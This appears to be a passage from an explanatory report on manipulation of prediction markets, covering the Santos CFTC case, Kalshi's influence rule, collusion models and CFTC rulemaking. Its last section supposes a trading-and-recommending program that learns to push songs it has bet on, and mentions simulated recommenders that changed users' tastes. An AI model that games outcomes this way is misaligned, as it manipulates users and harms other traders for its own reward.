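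Manipulators might have adapted by spreading their trades over the whole final minute. To check, Dai and colleagues flagged the tenth of rounds with the largest net order flow in the last 60 seconds, relative to its earlier level. Underdogs won more often in these rounds when the late trading favoured them, but real news would have the same effect. About $5,700 changed hands in each flagged round and $5,600 in each of the others, so large late trades no longer came with unusual gains.

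In the new rounds, the profit rule picked out 184 wallets that had made $1.1 million in flagged rounds. They had also made $3.5 million in the other rounds, which suggests that they were simply successful traders. Their $1.1 million is a rough estimate of the profit the rule finds when pushes are no longer profitable. It is far below the $7.4 million from before the change, even allowing for a fall of more than a third in trading per round, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the earlier profit.

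Averaging also makes the end of a round less exciting, because five sixths of the final price is already fixed with ten seconds left. The share of rounds still close to even odds with ten seconds left fell from 4.0% to 0.4%, and the share of trading in those last ten seconds fell from 6.7% to 1.0%. Dai and colleagues suggest other remedies they have not tested, including ending rounds at a random moment, capping positions and taxing late Bitcoin trades.

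### Which other contracts are exposed

The same trade could work on any contract that depends on a small price change, settles on a single reading, and pays enough to cover the cost of moving the price. Polymarket also offers five-minute contracts on smaller cryptocurrencies, whose prices are probably easier to move than Bitcoin's. But people bet much less on these contracts, so a manipulator has less to win. Polymarket's hourly and daily Bitcoin contracts settle on one exchange's price, so they lack even the limited protection of a pooled feed.

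Other exchanges have adopted similar contracts with different safeguards. In August 2026 Kalshi launched fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver. The futures exchange CME lists hourly contracts that settle on an average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds, weighted by trade size. Nasdaq's contracts on its index of 100 large companies last at least a week and settle on prices from the closing auction, which combines many people's orders. Cboe, another US exchange, offers contracts on the S&P 500 share index that expire the same day or the next. Whether such a contract is too easy to manipulate depends on both what it covers and how it sets the final price. This is also a legal question in the United States.

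Dai and colleagues studied only Bitcoin, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for shares or metals, and their results provide little evidence about contracts on elections or central bank decisions.

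## George Santos and other traders who control the event

A person whom a contract is about can sometimes decide its outcome without spending anything, whereas pushing Bitcoin's price takes a lot of money. In February 2026 Kalshi offered contracts on whether George Santos, a former member of the US House of Representatives, would attend the president's State of the Union address on the 24th. Santos traded them himself. On 31 July he settled a case with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates Kalshi and similar exchanges. The case was the agency's first alleging market manipulation in a prediction market.

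### Posts about a suit, a storm and an airport

*CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026), a summary of the CFTC's order by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the sequence of posts and trades.

| Date | What Santos posted | Price of "yes" | What Santos traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 February | – | – | Bought "yes" contracts |
| 22 February | A question about which suit to wear to the address | Rose sharply within hours | Sold all his "yes" contracts |
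| 23 February | That his trip was "a nightmare" and the weather might cancel the address | Fell | – |
| Hours later | A video insisting that he would attend | Rose | Began buying "no" about 40 minutes later |
| 24 February | That he was watching from an airport television | Fell | Sold his "no" contracts |

Santos did not attend. He made $17,569.98, according to NOTUS's *George Santos Settles Kalshi Insider Trading Case With the CFTC*. He agreed to repay it, pay a $17,500 fine and stay out of CFTC-regulated markets for three years, without admitting or denying the findings. Kalshi had noticed the trades and referred them to the CFTC. It also banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times its own slightly higher estimate of his profit, according to its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission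 fines George Santos for alleged manipulative trading* reports that Kalshi's enforcement director said the exchange would try to reimburse affected traders from any penalty it collected.

Switching sides let Santos profit from price movements in both directions. In an example with invented prices, he buys "yes" at 40 cents and sells it at 70 after the post about the suit. He then buys "no" at 30 cents and sells it at 80 after the post from the airport, for a total profit of 80 cents per contract. Someone who knew from the start that he would stay away could have bought "no" at 60 cents and made only 40.

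This was price manipulation because Santos made his money by moving the price. The order does not depend on whether he stayed away to win a bet. His control over the event still mattered because traders had no better source on his plans than Santos.

The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* (2026) quotes an innocent explanation from Santos's lawyer. The lawyer said that Santos had booked flights and a hotel, that winter storms disrupted the journey, and that he bet on "no" once he realized he could not get there safely. The storms were widely reported. But Santos began betting against his attendance 40 minutes after promising to attend, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with this explanation. Travel plans can fall through in 40 minutes, though, and no court has weighed the evidence because he settled.

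### Why insider-trading law did not fit

In its earlier prediction-market cases, the CFTC accused traders of misusing someone else's confidential information and breaking a duty to its source. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier, allegedly used classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, allegedly used internal data to bet on the company's annual list of popular searches.

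Santos's travel plans were his own, so he had no duty to keep them secret or to refrain from using them. But Akin Gump points out that the CFTC could have accused an aide of misusing Santos's information if the aide had traded after learning that Santos had cancelled his flight but before the news came out.

The CFTC instead used Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the agency's Rule 180.1. As Foley's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) explains, these prohibit intentional or reckless manipulation and fraud in connection with a swap, a legal category that includes the contracts Santos traded. The CFTC found that he had traded on an event he could influence and had knowingly misled the public to move the price.

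A trader who said nothing in public would be harder to charge. Suppose Santos had planned to attend, bought "no" contracts, posted nothing and stayed at home so that the contracts would pay out. This would have been outcome manipulation, but he would not have lied. Akin Gump thinks the CFTC could still bring a manipulation case against someone who trades and then acts to influence the event, but to win, the agency would have to prove why he stayed at home.

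### Kalshi's ban on traders with influence

Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z) forbids people to trade on any event they can influence, directly or indirectly, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". The rule applies whatever the trader's motive, and Kalshi does not have to show that the trader lied, broke a duty or used their influence.

Kalshi applied this rule to two candidates who had traded on their own races. It fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and a candidate in Virginia's Democratic primary for the US Senate $6,229.30, and suspended both for five years. The rule applies whether a candidate bets on winning or losing, although a bet on winning doesn't give the candidate a new reason to lose.

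Read literally, the rule would bar every voter from election contracts and every Spotify listener from contracts on the charts. Kalshi sells election contracts to American voters, so it evidently doesn't apply the rule that way. But this leaves people such as donors, campaign volunteers and journalists unsure whether they may trade. Akin Gump suggests that investment firms consider requiring staff to get permission before they trade or comment publicly on events the firm can influence.

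### Two people who trade and then vote

Santos alone decided whether he would attend, but when several people share control of an event, each has to guess what the others will do. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, fully analyzes the game described near the start, in which two people receive private hints, trade in turn and then vote on the outcome. Suppose the players, Alice and Bob, are the two members of a committee. The contract pays $1 if both vote yes, 50 cents if they split, and nothing if both vote no. The market opens at 50 cents under Hanson's logarithmic rule, and Alice trades first, knowing only the probability that Bob will trade too.

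Alice always votes for whatever earns her the most. Bob does the same if he has traded, and otherwise he votes according to his hint.

If Alice has pushed the price up, Bob knows she will vote yes, because that raises her payoff however he votes. If he trades, he can join her by voting yes and pushing the price to $1, or oppose her by voting no and returning the price to 50 cents. Either way, he knows what the contract will pay. The table shows their profits with b = $100.

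| Alice's price | Bob's profit if he votes yes | Bob's profit if he votes no | Alice's profit after Bob's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | $35.67 | $8.72 | $33.65 |
| 80 cents | $22.31 | $22.31 | $47.00 |
| 90 cents | $10.54 | $51.08 | −$51.08 |

At 80 cents both choices pay Bob the same, and in the equilibrium he joins Alice regardless of his hint. If she pushed the price any higher, cooperating would earn him too little, and he would vote against her. At 80 cents, they take the full $69.31 that the sponsor can lose, and Alice gets 68% of it.

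When Alice is nearly sure that Bob won't trade, she instead sets a price from which onlookers can work out her hint. Suppose both answers were equally likely beforehand, each hint is right 90% of the time, and Alice's hint is "yes". The chance that Bob's hint is also "yes" is then 82%. If he certainly won't trade, she sets the price at the average payout, which is (1 + 0.82)/2, or 91 cents. If hints were right only 60% of the time, the chance of a matching hint would be 52%, and she would set the price at 76 cents.

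This information disappears once Bob's chance of trading exceeds about 4% with the reliable hints, or 17% with the unreliable ones, because Alice then sets the price at 80 cents in both cases. If Bob trades half the time, for example, the contract is worth 95.5 cents on average with reliable hints and 88 cents with unreliable ones, but an onlooker cannot tell from Alice's price which case applies.

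Under the logarithmic rule, a chance above 20% that the other decider will trade is always enough for the collusive result, so prices stay informative only when that chance is very low. This is discouraging for bans like Kalshi's, because if Alice ignores the ban, her price will be informative only if she is almost certain that Bob will obey it.

Chakraborty and Das limited the game to two players so that each would have a large influence. If other people also vote but do not trade, Alice and Bob control less of the result. Both kinds of equilibrium still exist in the case the paper sketches, but Bob can no longer be sure of the outcome, so the final price is only his best estimate of it. The game is therefore a better guide to a committee or a small product team than to a national election. It also resembles exchanges where traders vote on disputed results, and the paper compares it to Augur,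 whose users could bet on a question and then report the answer that settled it.

### How a contract gets listed

US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but lets the exchanges judge this themselves. Until 2000, they needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract. Since then, they have been able to certify that a contract meets the legal requirements and offer it the next business day.

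The CFTC's June 2026 rule proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, describes the agency's power to stop such a contract as limited. The agency can suspend the listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or seeks changes to the contract's terms, and it can bring an enforcement case. A separate provision lets it ban contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

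This system dates from a time when new event contracts were rare. Regulated exchanges listed about five a year from 2006 to 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026). Older exchanges have complained that prediction markets take advantage of self-certification, ArcaMax reports.

The CFTC's staff have tried to make exchanges use this process more carefully. In a letter of 12 March 2026, they left it in place but asked exchanges to consider which contracts were easiest to manipulate. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026) quotes the letter's examples from sport, which include injuries, fights and referees' decisions. The staff also named contracts that depend on the action of one person or a small group. Many such contracts were still on sale in August.

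A second letter, in July, was about exchanges that used one broad template to certify many possible contracts. According to Lowenstein's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Self-Certification of Event Contracts*, the staff want to assess the risk of manipulation separately for each settlement source. Markets Media adds that exchanges may still certify closely related contracts as a class, but that the staff may recommend suspending a contract or make the exchange submit it again. A separate review of each source might have drawn attention to the Paris contracts' reliance on one thermometer.

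### The proposals of June and October

The June proposal sets out how the CFTC would use its power to ban contracts in the listed categories. It counts sport as gaming but would generally allow contracts on final scores, season results and players' overall statistics. It would disfavour other sports contracts, including those on injuries, referees' decisions, isolated moments of play and school sport, according to RotoWire's *Trump Administration Prediction Market Proposal Leaves Sports Trading Intact*. National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026) reports that each review would follow a 90-day process.

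These rules would probably not have stopped the contract on Santos. The CFTC places elections, legislative votes and other political events outside the categories it can ban in this way, and a politician's attendance at a speech seems to be such an event. The main safeguard would then be the general requirement about manipulation.

In the Commodity Exchange Act, the reference to events "beyond the control of the parties" to a contract is part of a definition that helps determine which contracts the CFTC may review and possibly ban. The phrase does not forbid people from trading on events they control.

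*CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes two more rules that the CFTC published on 9 October. One excludes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and took effect on publication. The other is a proposal to include certain event contracts in that definition, and *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (Crowdfund Insider, 2026) reproduces the agency's request for comments. *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* (Keely, 2026) explains that the proposal is meant to confirm that the CFTC, not the states, regulates contracts on sport, politics and culture. More than a dozen states have challenged the sports contracts as illegal betting.

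Comments on the June proposal closed on 27 July. Neither it nor the October proposal binds exchanges unless the CFTC adopts a final version.

### Watching the traders or barring the contract

The CFTC gives three main reasons for allowing most event contracts under supervision. Their prices can inform business decisions. A ban would push trading to foreign exchanges outside US supervision. And a single player can't easily fix a result that depends on many people's actions over a whole game, and investigators may notice unusual play by anyone who tries.

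Kalshi points to Santos as evidence that supervision works, since its staff found the trades and supplied the evidence for the CFTC's case. But Santos was easy to catch because he held the account in his own name and posted his misleading statements in public. A person who traded through a friend and said nothing would leave much less evidence, and the number of cases that exchanges catch doesn't indicate how many they miss.

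The CFTC's fine was about equal to the profit, so with that fine alone, a scheme like this would make money on average if the chance of detection were below 50%. Kalshi's penalty lowers that threshold to about 17%. This calculation ignores legal fees, the trading bans and public embarrassment, but it suggests that most of the financial deterrent came from Kalshi.

PTG (2026), a group of trading firms, supports the June proposal and contracts on aggregate results, but wants regulators to refuse "mention" markets, which pay if a particular person says a particular word. It had earlier taken the same position on contracts that depend on one person's discretion. A speaker can change the result of a mention market just by choosing whether to say the word, and has no teammates or opponents who might prevent it.

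The June proposal contains another argument against these contracts, although the CFTC applies it only to the categories it can ban. If one person holds nearly all the useful information about an event and may not trade, everyone else is guessing, and the price gives the public little information. Kalshi's rule therefore makes a contract that depends on one person's choice fairer but less informative.

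However, banning every contract that one person can decide would go too far. The CFTC notes that businesses may want protection against a new tariff or law, which they cannot easily get from other financial markets. A president may have the final say on a tariff, but changing one to win a bet would affect whole industries and attract scrutiny. A speaker can skip a speech or add a word to it with almost no effort or consequence. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when one person can easily change the outcome and few other people need the contract.

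### Software that influences an outcome without intent

Investigators could examine Santos's posts for signs of intent, but a program that learns by trial and error may influence an event without anyone having planned it. Suppose a music service uses one program both to recommend songs and to trade contracts on the charts, and rewards it for total profit. The program might learn to recommend a song more often after buying contracts on it, much as the simulated recommenders learned to change their users' tastes.

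Section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1 require intent or recklessness, so the CFTC would probably have to show that the people who built or ran the program acted intentionally or recklessly. Engineers who had seen the pattern in tests and left the program running might well have been reckless. Engineers with no reason to suspect it might have broken neither provision, even though other traders would have lost just as much money. How a court would treat such a case is uncertain.

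Kalshi's rules are broader. The music service can influence the charts, so Rule 5.17(z) would bar it from trading these contracts, whatever its program or staff intended. Rule 5.17(n) also covers activity that "has the effect of" manipulating the market, but it refers to manipulation in violation of federal law, so it may still require intent or recklessness.

The federal provisions and Kalshi's rules apply only when someone trades a contract. A recommender rewarded only for clicks trades no contracts, so the provisions and rules would not apply to it, however much it changed what its users did.
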